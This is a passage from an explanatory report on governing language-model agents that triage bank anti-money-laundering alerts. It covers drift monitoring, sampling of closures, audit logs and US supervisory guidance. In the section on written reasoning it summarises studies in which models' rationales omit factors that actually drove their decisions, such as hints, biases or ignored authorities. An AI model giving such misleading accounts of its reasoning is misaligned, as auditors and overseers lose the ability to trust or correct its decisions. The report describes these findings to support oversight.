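Better evidence will matter more as these agents start to close alerts themselves. In June 2026, Nasdaq Verafin (2026) announced that selected agents would be able to do this from the third quarter, and that each institution would choose how much human review to keep. More than 650 institutions had already adopted its agents. Before reducing review, a bank could give investigators the same planted errors with and without the agents' research, and compare how many they catch and how long they take.

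## Monitoring after release

A triage system that passed its release gate in January may be outside its validated quality limits by June, even if nobody at the bank has changed it. The table lists the usual causes.

| Change | How the bank finds out | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt or setting | Its own change log | Full retest before use |
| Revised policy | Its own change log | Update the reference answers, then a full retest |
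| Vendor changes the model | A notice from the vendor, or changed answers to fixed cases | Stop automatic closing, then a full retest |
| New product or customer type | Its own business plans | Investigators decide these alerts until the new case type passes |
| New laundering method | Sampled closures, investigators, warnings from the police | Build reference cases for it, and retest after any fix |

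A full retest repeats every stage of the release gate. A new prompt, policy or model requires one because it can alter decisions on every case type. A new product mostly affects alerts about that product, unless it changes the mix of cases so much that the routing threshold is no longer valid.

A policy revision is easy to overlook because it can make the system's answers wrong without changing them. Investigators have to decide the affected reference cases again, or the gate will test the system against the old policy. Naik and colleagues warn that LLM judges can also drift when a policy changes, so the bank has to recalibrate them.

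New laundering methods and gradual business growth have no clear start date, so a bank can ignore them for years. According to the US Department of Justice, TD Bank failed to make needed updates to its conventional monitoring system from at least 2014 to 2022, while the volume and risk of its business grew. The system covered only about 8% of transaction volume.

### When the vendor changes the model

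A bank that uses a model through a vendor's online interface (an API) selects it by name. Some names are aliases, which the vendor can point to a newer model at any time, and others are snapshots, which should stay fixed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers, all of which offer dated or numbered versions. Only five document a name that customers can pin to one snapshot, and only two publish a list of the snapshots behind their aliases. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

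Even a model snapshot may behave differently over time, because the provider can change the hidden instructions, safety filters or hardware around it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this drift, which happens while the model's label stays the same, from cases where the provider substitutes another model. None of the nine providers studied published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. Abraham and Bucknall used only public information, so a bank may be able to learn more under its contract with a provider.

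Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often models change. They checked 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes on 29 of them. Their test sends the single letter "x" and records the log probabilities the model assigns to the likeliest next tokens (words or word fragments). These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the test works as follows:

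1. Send ten requests at each of two dates and average each token's log probability for each date.
2. Take the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
3. Shuffle the twenty results between the dates many times, and count how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large.

The log-probability test can detect a single extra training step and costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats such monitoring as a balance between false alarms, missed changes and cost. At a 1% significance level, an hourly test would give about 88 false alarms a year. A true alarm may come from a harmless hardware change, so it is a reason to test the triage system but doesn't prove that the system got worse.

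A more direct check is to rerun a fixed set of 200 reference cases every week and count the changed recommendations. Some will change even if the system has not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. If a bank's system does so 3% of the time, about six of the 200 recommendations will change in a normal week, and more than 13 would justify an alarm.

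*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that firms test model updates before choosing to adopt them, as they do with other software updates. This is easiest with a model the bank hosts itself, since no vendor can change it.

### Sampling the closed alerts

Investigators have to review some of the closed alerts to estimate how many suspicious ones the system closes, because checks on the model don't show this. In the earlier example, the system closed 6,000 of 10,000 alerts in a month, and 12 of those closures (0.2%) were misses. At that rate, a random sample of 300 closed alerts has a 55% chance (0.998³⁰⁰) of containing no misses. By the 3/n rule, a sample with no misses shows only that the miss rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. For a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, the bank needs about 1,500 reviews. At $50 each, these would cost $75,000, a quarter of what the bank saves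 each month by closing alerts automatically. The bank could instead review 300 alerts a month for five months, provided the system and its cases stay much the same.

Finding a miss is also easier than measuring the miss rate. If 1,500 reviews turn up three misses, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.04% to 0.6%. If investigators overlook 20% of the misses they review, the bank needs about 1,870 reviews for the same 95% chance of finding one. Investigators should review the sampled alerts blind, mixed in with their ordinary work, because they may look less carefully at an alert if they know the system has already closed it.

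The bank can find more misses with the same number of reviews by sampling riskier closures more heavily. In the example, 10 of the 12 misses were among the 2,000 closures the system ranked riskiest, and the other two were among the middle 2,000. The table compares three ways to choose 300 alerts at those miss rates.

| Sample | Safest 2,000 | Middle 2,000 | Riskiest 2,000 | Chance of finding a miss |
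|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | about 100 | about 100 | about 100 | 45% |
| Stratified | 50 | 50 | 200 | 65% |
| Risk-weighted | about 10 | about 50 | about 240 | 71% |

In a random sample, every closed alert has the same chance of selection. For a stratified sample, the bank divides the alerts into groups, such as by case type, and takes a set number from each. Grouping by case type helps with rare types. If only 40 closures concern trade invoices, a random sample of 300 will contain about two of them, but a stratified sample can include all 40.

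In a risk-weighted sample, an alert's chance of selection rises with its risk score. This method finds the most misses if the scores are good, but it relies on the scores the sample is supposed to test. If the system classifies a new laundering scheme as ordinary business, the resulting alerts will be among the 2,000 with the lowest risk scores, of which investigators review only about ten.

As with reference cases, the bank has to weight an uneven sample, here by counting each miss as 1 divided by its chance of selection:

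estimated misses = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over the misses found

In the stratified sample, investigators review one in ten of the riskiest alerts, so a miss there counts as ten. If they find only that miss, the estimate is ten misses in 6,000 closures, or 0.17%. Without this weighting, one miss in 300 reviews would give an estimate of 0.33%. Very uneven sampling rates make the estimate unstable, since one miss among the safest alerts in the risk-weighted sample would count as 200. Weighting can't correct for alerts that had no chance of selection, so investigators need to review at least some alerts from every group.

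Sampling is useful only if the bank acts on the results. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts from its conventional monitoring software, partly to limit staffing. From 2007, the bank had investigators review a sample of the activity just below the cut-off. In November 2011, its staff concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the sampled transactions had led to a SAR. This rate wouldn't apply to everything below the cut-off, because the sample came from the riskiest part, but it was a clear reason to review more alerts.

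In April 2012, the bank stopped the sampling and kept the caps. A later look-back review of only part of the period led to more than 2,000 late SARs, on transactions worth over $700 million. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty against the bank and fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. A bank can reduce this risk by deciding before it samples what miss rate will stop automatic closing, and by giving that decision to someone who does not pay for the reviews.

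### When only escalated cases get labels

Investigators' decisions on live alerts provide new reference cases with little extra work, but they leave out the alerts that the system closed. The release gate of Naik and colleagues has a similar gap. It adds the disputed and low-confidence outputs that people reviewed to the next reference set, but not the errors that every judge passed with high confidence.

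In the example month, 188 suspicious alerts reached investigators and the system closed the other 12. Suppose investigators judged every alert they reviewed correctly, and the bank builds its next test only from those alerts. The current system will appear to have missed none of the 188 suspicious alerts in the test, when it missed 12 of 200, or 6%, that month. Suppose also that a candidate replacement would close five of those 188 but catch all 12 that the current system missed. The test would show five misses for the candidate and none for the current system, so the bank would reject a system that would have cut its misses from 12 to five.

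This is selective-label bias. If the bank repeats the process, each new test favours systems that miss the same cases as the previous system. The bank can correct this by adding the randomly sampled closures, weighted in the same way. A sample of 300 a month will yield only about seven misses a year, so the bank also needs constructed cases for schemes it has reason to worry about.

### Drift measures and alarm limits

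Sampling is slow, so the bank also needs measures that can change within days. The table gives invented figures for 500 alerts a day, of which investigators review 200.

| Measure | Normal | Alarm limits | What a change could mean |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Input mix, weekly | Index near 0 | Above 0.25 | New products, customers or monitoring rules |
| Escalation rate, daily | 11% | 6.8% to 15.2% | A changed model, or different customers |
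| Override rate, weekly | 3% | 1.4% to 4.6% | Worse recommendations, or less careful review |
| Drafts that fail a check, daily | 4% | 1.4% to 6.6% | A changed model, or missing data |

The index for the input mix is the population stability index, which is common in credit scoring:

sum over case types of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If structuring falls from 90% to 60% of alerts and trade invoices rise from 10% to 40%, the population stability index is 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54. By convention, anything above 0.25 is a large shift.

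The other limits are three standard errors on either side of the normal rate p, or p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n) for n alerts. The override rate needs a week's data because its daily limits would be too wide. A reading falls outside these limits by chance about once in 370 times, so a bank that tracks 40 measures every day should expect a false alarm roughly every nine days.

The fixed reference cases help explain an alarm. If the escalation rate falls and the recommendations on those cases have also changed, the system has probably changed. If those recommendations are the same, the cause is more likely to be the customers, the incoming data or the monitoring rules.

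These measures may all miss a new laundering method that looks like normal business. Research offers little guidance, as only one of the 18 fraud and investigation sources in Gabani's review focused on drift. That study used a detector to flag conversations whose meaning had shifted and a second language model to decide whether they were harmless. Gabani calls for research on alarms that trigger predefined actions instead of only appearing on a dashboard.

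### One incident from alarm to look-back

Suppose an engineer has mistakenly configured the bank's system to use a model alias, and the vendor points that alias to a new model on a Wednesday. On Thursday, the escalation rate drops to 5%, below the lower limit of 6.8%.

1. **Stop.** On Thursday evening the bank switches off automatic closing, so every new alert goes to an investigator.
2. **Diagnose.** The input mix is normal, but 31 of the 200 fixed cases now get a different recommendation, up from six on Monday. The engineer finds the alias.
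3. **Roll back.** The bank restores the whole earlier system version, including the old snapshot, and reruns the fixed cases. Only five recommendations differ. If the vendor had withdrawn the old snapshot, investigators would have had to decide every alert until another version passed the gate.
4. **Set the period.** The look-back review covers every closure since Monday's normal result, because the bank can't verify the vendor's date. The system closed 1,300 alerts in that time.
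5. **Re-examine.** The restored version would also have closed 1,150 of these and sent 150 to investigators. They review all 150 and find six suspicious cases.
6. **Sample the rest.** Investigators also review a random 300 of the 1,150 and find no misses. At 95% confidence, the 1,150 contain at most nine.
7. **Correct the records.** The six alerts become cases. Staff also correct the customers' files, since the system could otherwise treat a wrong dismissal as part of a clean history.

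The bank could review the remaining 850 closures for $42,500. At the usual miss rate, those closures would contain about two misses, so the bank could reasonably stop here if it records why. It adds the six cases to the reference set and then puts the new model through the release gate. If the bank had checked the system only once a month, the look-back could have covered more than 6,000 closures.

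### Wrongly closed alerts at Coinbase

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) *Consent Order* (2023) describes how human contractors for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made errors when closing thousands of alerts in early 2022. The order does not mention a language model.

By late 2021, Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts. It hired over a thousand contractors to clear them and told NYDFS in April 2022 that the backlog was gone. But its own quality reviews had found serious problems by March. In May it hired an audit firm to check the work of three contractor firms, which had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. More than half of the sampled alerts failed. At one firm, 96% of the 186 sampled alerts of one kind failed, and Coinbase decided to re-review about 11,000 alerts that firm had cleared. It later added about 41,000 from another firm. Coinbase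 paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance.

A failed quality check doesn't mean the alert was suspicious, so these rates aren't miss rates. But they were so high that even a very small sample would have exposed the problem. If half the alerts fail, the chance that 20 random ones all pass is about one in a million. Coinbase initially had no system for auditing the contractors' quality control, and the shrinking backlog made the work look successful.

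Records of completed reviews can also be false. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), two compliance employees at the broker Canaccord Genuity falsified records to suggest that they were reviewing surveillance reports. Some reports had gone unreviewed for months or years, and preliminary look-back results show at least 160 SARs that the firm should have filed.

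A separate case at Coinbase's European subsidiary shows how long a look-back can take. Five of its 21 conventional screening rules did not work properly. Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025) quotes the company as saying it made three coding errors and fixed them within two to three weeks of detecting them. The dates below come from the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025).

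| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 to April 2022 | The system fails to screen 30.4 million transactions fully |
| August 2022 | Rescreening ends, with 184,790 transactions needing review |
| May 2023 | The review begins |
| November 2023 | Coinbase Europe tells the Central Bank |
| March 2025 | The review ends, after 2,708 reports of suspicious transactions |

Nine months passed between the rescreening and the start of the review. Ten investigators who each reviewed 20 transactions a day would have needed 924 working days, or nearly four years, to finish it. A firm facing a look-back of this size will probably have to hire temporary reviewers, and it should sample their work from the first day.

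## The audit trail

A look-back is possible only if the bank can still tell what data the system received and what it did when it closed each alert. An auditor may have to work this out from the audit trail years later.

### What a decision record contains

Here is a record for the café alert, with invented details. The system's second draft passed every check even though the reason it gave was wrong, and an investigator caught the mistake.

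| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | No. 20417, structuring rule, Friday 23 October 2026, 16:12 |
| Evidence supplied, in order | T1, T2, T3 (cash deposits of $9,400, $9,700 and $9,200); K1 (profile: $12,000 in cash a week); structuring policy; full text stored |
| Evidence missing | Till records |
| System version | Model build 3, prompt 14, settings 2, data sources 5, policy of 1 September 2026 |
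| Request and reply | Stored exactly as sent and received |
| Draft 1 | "No action"; failed the label, citation and amount checks |
| Draft 2 | Dismiss, 93% confidence; passed all checks |
| Routing reason | Approved use requires review of every recommendation |
| Investigator | No. 118, Monday 26 October, 09:40 to 09:58; saw the recommendation first |
| Action | Rejected the dismissal and escalated |
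| Reasons | "Deposits are over twice the profile figure, so K1 contradicts the draft. Need till records." |

The record has to store the evidence itself, because a link to the customer's profile would show an auditor in 2028 the profile as it stands in 2028. If the café's expected takings had risen to $30,000 a week by then, the mistaken dismissal would look correct. Torres and colleagues' design also gives each item of evidence an effective date and a label that controls who may see it.

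An auditor could compare the version numbers in the record with the release gate's logs to check whether the bank had tested this exact combination. Naik and colleagues log the dataset, prompt, model, settings, judge and policy versions at every stage of their gate. The failed draft belongs in the record too, because it shows that the system first cited a transaction that wasn't in the evidence.

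A tidy log can still be wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes three faults in the logs of its own experiments. The logs recorded a temperature of zero for Claude models, but the software had never sent that setting. When the software couldn't find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default ("investigate", for compliance alerts) without marking it as one. It also rewrote the logs of cases where the decision changed between runs, and left the results of the model's lookups blank. A bank can avoid such faults by saving each request and reply before any other software interprets them.

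### Replaying, reconstructing and justifying

An auditor could use this record to replay the computation, reconstruct the decision or justify it. Replaying means sending the same request to the same model version to see whether it returns the same output. Reconstructing means working out what evidence the system had, what it produced and what the investigator did. Justifying means showing that the decision was reasonable under the policy in force at the time.

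A bank can do one of these without the others. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, the bank can't replay the café alert but can still reconstruct what happened. An exact replay doesn't justify a decision if the system repeats a mistake. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a small model that had to escalate any accounting difference of 1,000 cents or more but answered "investigate" in all three runs when the difference was 2,000 cents.

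### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks one. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters that choice. At zero, the software always takes the likeliest token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, for reasons that Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* sets out:

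1. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but working out 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.
2. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
3. To save time, the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Other customers' traffic therefore slightly changes the probabilities for the bank's prompt.
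4. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one comes first, and everything after it follows from a different text.

The lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In total, there were 80 different answers.

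According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these numerical variations are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An alert is therefore more likely to get a different answer on replay when "dismiss" and "monitor" are almost equally probable.

Software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size can make a model's answers repeatable. With it, all 1,000 answers in one test were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, criticises such software because the slowdown applies even when only some of the work needs to be repeatable.

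A bank can make this change on models it hosts, but for other models it depends on the vendor and may not even be able to set the temperature. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing patients' details from medical notes, reports that Amazon's Bedrock service rejected the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.8.

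### How consistent models are on financial tasks

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) had five models answer questions about company filings, write client summaries and turn questions into database queries. They ran each test 16 times and counted identical outputs. At temperature zero, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave identical outputs on every task. On the filings, Llama-3.3-70B was consistent 75% of the time and Mistral Medium 56%. GPT-OSS-120B did not exceed 12.5% on any task. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models suit regulated work and that very large ones are inconsistent because of their architecture.

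The second conclusion doesn't hold, because Thinking Machines Lab made a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B fully repeatable by changing only the software that ran it. The test was also strict, since two outputs counted as different if they differed by one comma. Even 16 identical outputs out of 16 only support a true consistency rate above about 81%. A bank that chose a weaker model for its consistency might get the same mistakes every time.

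Later experiments compare repeated runs by both their decisions and the steps that led to them. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, models triaged up to 50 invented compliance alerts and could check sanctions, fetch a customer profile and calculate a risk score. The table gives the share of alerts on which all runs matched.

| Model | Runs per alert | Same decision | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
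| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68% | 66% |

More runs give a model more chances to contradict itself. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will give the same answer in every run on 73% of alerts with three runs, but on only 43% with eight. The models with eight runs therefore did better than the percentages suggest.

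*DFAH-Bench* repeated the exercise in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on compliance alerts and data-quality problems. About 95% of Terra's runs and 94% of Sonnet's gave the most common decision for their case. Each case had three runs, so up to 15% of Terra's cases and 17% of Sonnet's had a run that disagreed. Only 52% of Terra's runs and 45% of Sonnet's followed the most common path, where a path includes the inputs and results of each lookup.

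Some of those differences were only in wording, but others affected the evidence. In one data-quality case, all three runs used the same four tools in the same order and escalated the case. But one run worded its search of past fixes differently and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases. No independent experts judged which differences mattered.

Newer models still sometimes reach different conclusions when they repeat an analysis. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three leading models each analysed the same financial data three times. Each model's three runs reached the same conclusion on 70% to 85% of the samples, depending on the model and the data.

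A bank therefore can't rely on replaying a prompt to recover an output it failed to store. If an auditor replays the café prompt and gets "monitor", this doesn't show that anyone altered the record. The auditor can learn more by replaying the prompt repeatedly. If 20 replays split evenly between "dismiss" and "monitor", the alert was a borderline case for the system, whatever confidence it reported.

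### Whether written reasoning shows why a model decided

The record shows that the reason given in the café draft contradicted the draft's own evidence. It is harder to detect a rationale that reads well but leaves out what influenced the decision.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for hidden factors in loan, hiring and university admission decisions by seven models. They made pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. They counted an attribute as hidden if it shifted decisions significantly but the models cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

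Two loan applications had identical finances but a different sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one because of the applicant's debt relative to income and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Two Gemma models favoured formally written applications by three to four points. These effects are small, and some edits may have changed more than the intended attribute. An auditor who read the files one at a time would probably not have noticed them.

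The order of the material can affect a model's answer, as it can with LLM judges. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model that had to pick shows from a list of 14 chose *Phineas and Ferb* in 30 of 30 responses when it was listed first, but in only four of 30 when it was listed last. The café record therefore lists the evidence in the order the model received it.

Some models write out their reasoning before answering, which can reveal more than the answer alone. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions containing hints, such as a suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. An earlier, similar test found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

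Acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the intermediate reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, according to a keyword count. A bank should therefore store the intermediate text whenever the vendor provides it. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

As with cited evidence, naming the right rule doesn't show that a model applied it. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) had seven open-weight models decide legal questions and name the authority behind each verdict. The models named the correct authority 67% to 100% of the time. But on two sets of court cases, only 30% to 77% of verdicts changed when the researchers substituted an unrelated authority. On a third set, where they replaced the name of the precedent with a placeholder, at most 22% changed.

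Some verdicts should have stayed the same, since two laws can lead to the same result. But rewording the question changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in one set of human-rights cases, so some of the changes may have been unrelated to the law. A model may also mention a fact that has little effect on its decision. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged an increased probability in at least 92% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

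An auditor can check the claims in a rationale against the evidence, which helps to justify the decision. But the rationale is weak evidence of what caused the decision. For example, the customer's nationality may still have affected the decision even if the rationale doesn't mention it.

To investigate causes, the auditor has to change facts and rerun the model, as in the counterfactual checks on live outputs. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) adds a control. When a model says it rejected an option because a fact was missing, the researchers supply that fact in one rerun and an unrelated sentence of about the same length in another. If a model said it escalated the café alert because there were no till records, an auditor could add matching till records in some runs and an irrelevant document in others. If the stated reason was the real one, the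 till records should change the recommendation far more often than the irrelevant document does.

### Hash-chained logs

Even a complete record is worth little if someone can quietly alter it after a problem comes to light. A hash-chained log makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different code. The log works as follows:

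1. The software saves a record and calculates a hash from that record and the previous record's hash together.
2. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record.
3. Every day, the bank sends the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an external auditor.
4. To check the log, the auditor recalculates the chain and compares it with the hashes received.

If a manager changed "escalated" to "dismissed" in the café record in November, the hashes would no longer match the auditor's copies. Without those copies, a manager with full access could recalculate the whole chain and hide the change.

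The chain doesn't show that a record was true when someone wrote it. The Canaccord employees who falsified records of their reviews could have entered the same falsehoods in a hash-chained log, which would have preserved them unchanged.

A hash chain doesn't show that the log is complete, because it can't detect deletions made before the software calculates the hash. *DFAH-Bench* deleted either the first tool call or all tool calls from records of 48 runs. The shortened records still agreed perfectly across repeated runs, and a format check accepted them all. A check for required tools caught half the deletions, and comparison with a second log, made as each tool finished, caught all of them. The bank therefore also needs an independent count. If the monitoring software generated 500 alerts in a day, the log should contain 500 outcomes or open items.

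### Confidentiality, retention and cost

The café record ends with the escalation and doesn't show whether the bank filed a suspicious activity report (SAR). US law forbids a bank and its staff to disclose a SAR or any information that would reveal that one exists. This covers a log entry reading "SAR filed" but not the underlying transactions. FinCEN also expects banks to protect documents showing that they did not file, because if banks released those, a refusal to release one would suggest that the bank had filed.

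The filing decision belongs in a separate, restricted store. Even the reason for routing an alert can reveal a suspicious activity report (SAR). The specimen quality envelope excludes customers with an earlier SAR, so a log that cites this exclusion when an alert goes to an investigator reveals that report. A neutral code would avoid the problem, as long as few people can look up its meaning. The bank also has to keep this information out of engineers' debugging tools, which often copy whole prompts.

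US banks must keep a filed SAR and its supporting documents for five years after filing. EU rules generally require firms to keep customer due diligence records for five years after the relationship ends and then delete the personal data, with some exceptions. These rules barely cover prompts and failed drafts, so the bank needs its own policy for them. Five years may be too short for a look-back, since TD Bank's monitoring failures lasted at least eight years. But keeping everything indefinitely exposes more customers if someone steals the data.

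Deleting a record normally breaks a hash chain. The bank can avoid this by storing the records elsewhere and chaining only their hashes, so it can delete a record and leave its hash in place.

If a system handles 10,000 alerts a month and each takes up 200 kilobytes, five years of records come to 120 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month to store at typical cloud prices. Controlling access and answering requests for records will cost far more.

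### The October 2025 guidance and automatic closures

In joint answers issued in October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies said there is "no requirement or expectation" under the Bank Secrecy Act that a bank document a decision not to file a SAR. FinCEN had encouraged such documentation since 2006 without requiring it. If a bank documents the decision anyway, a short statement will usually be enough, though a complex investigation may need more.

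The answers were meant to save work. Mondaq reports that Treasury Under Secretary John Hurley had acknowledged banks' complaints about "increasingly onerous" documentation. In the announcement of the answers (FinCEN, 2025), Hurley spoke of moving resources from low-value activity to the most significant threats.

That is a good argument for saving investigators' time. At FinCEN's figure of 25 minutes each, writing up 6,000 automatic closures a month would take 2,500 hours. But software can log those closures automatically, and the answers don't discourage this.

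A record also matters more when no person made the decision. An auditor can ask an investigator why she dismissed an alert last month, but has no one to ask about an alert the system closed automatically. In the earlier example of a changed model alias, the look-back worked only because the bank knew which alerts the system had closed and could run them again.

A full log carries a legal risk. If it shows that the model gave an alert a 3% chance of being suspicious, someone may later argue that the bank had reason to suspect the customer. But without a log, the bank couldn't show that it closed the alert under a rule it had tested. On balance, the bank should log every automatic closure in full and ask investigators to write one sentence when they dismiss an alert themselves.

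## What financial supervisors expect

US law requires banks to have an anti-money-laundering (AML) programme but leaves the choice of tools to them. No federal rule sets the number of reference cases a language model must pass, or requires a bank to log every alert the model closes. Supervisors publish guidance on managing these tools, but it doesn't have the force of law. Since April 2026, the main federal guidance on models has excluded language models.

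### From the 2011 guidance to its replacement

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk management, which is how a bank tests, approves, monitors and documents the models it relies on. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017. In 2021, the agencies issued a statement on how the guidance applied to AML systems.

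On 17 April 2026, the three agencies withdrew both documents and issued a replacement, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, but excludes fixed rules with no such theory behind them. In a footnote, the agencies also exclude generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which chooses and carries out its own steps, because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving".

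One triage system can therefore be partly inside the guidance and partly outside it:

| Part of the system | Covered by SR 26-2? |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule that flags cash deposits just under $10,000 | No |
| Statistical model that scores alerts for risk | Yes |
| Language model that recommends dismissing or escalating | No |
| Agent that gathers evidence | No |

For the excluded tools, the footnote says only that the bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls. The bank has to decide what testing is enough and be ready to explain why.

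The guidance isn't binding, even for the models it covers. Non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", an assurance that SR 11-7 did not include. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. First National Bank of Omaha is just above that threshold, but the guidance does not cover the AI agents that research its alerts.

SR 26-2 is still a useful template for validating a language model. It divides validation into three parts. The first, a review of conceptual soundness, examines the model's design and assumptions. Where theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance allows comparison with other models instead. The second, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes, though in AML work reference cases have to substitute for those outcomes. The third, ongoing monitoring, checks for changes in products, customers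 and data.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get it changed. A validation team would lack that standing if the manager who promised the savings from automation could overrule it. In urgent cases, the guidance allows a bank to use a model before it finishes validation, with limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. A bank that used a triage model before finishing validation might have investigators review every recommendation.

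SR 26-2 does not set an acceptable error rate. It refers to a bank's own "established performance thresholds", so even a bank that follows it closely has to set its own limit on misses.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would soon issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request only collects comments. The agencies had not issued it by mid-June, according to DefenseStorm (2026), which sells security and compliance services to banks. In September, PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) still described generative AI as outside federal model-risk guidance.

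### What still binds a US bank

The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) requires an AML programme to have internal policies and controls, a designated compliance officer, continuing staff training and an independent audit function. These requirements, and the duty to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on time, apply whether an investigator, a fixed rule or a language model triages the alerts. If a language model wrongly dismisses the café alert, the bank can't defend itself by saying that no guidance covered the model.

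FinCEN sets out the programme's details in a separate rule. In July 2024, it proposed that programmes be "effective, risk-based, and reasonably designed" and include a formal risk assessment. A rule change can affect how a bank shows that its programme works, but it can't remove the four elements, because Congress put them in the statute.

Banking supervisors can also act against unsafe or unsound practices. SR 26-2 preserves this power in its first footnote, which says supervisors may act on violations of law or unsafe practices "stemming from insufficient management of model risk". An examiner therefore shouldn't criticise a bank merely for lacking a document described in the guidance, but supervisors can act if poor testing leads to hundreds of missed reports.

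FinCEN, for example, penalized U.S. Bank for capping the number of alerts from its conventional software. FinCEN based its case on the bank's duties under the Bank Secrecy Act and didn't need a rule about how to set the software's thresholds.

| Source | Status | Does it reach a language model used for triage? |
|---|---|---|
| BSA programme and reporting duties | Law | Yes |
| Ban on unsafe or unsound practices | Law | Yes |
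| SR 26-2 and Bulletin 2026-13 | Guidance | No, though the bank can borrow the principles |
| OCC framework of November 2026 | Resource for examiners | Yes |
| State examiners' guide of September 2026 | Resource for examiners | Yes |
| Third-party risk guidance | Guidance, with a new version proposed | Yes, if a vendor supplies the model |

New York has a binding rule that covers triage in more detail. Part 504 of its banking regulations, in force since 2017, requires covered institutions to test their transaction monitoring before and after introducing it. They must also have written protocols for how staff investigate alerts, which people decide the outcome, and how they document the decision. Each year, the board or a senior officer must confirm compliance to the state. The rule predates language models, but a covered bank that lets a model close alerts would have to include that use in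 its protocols.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

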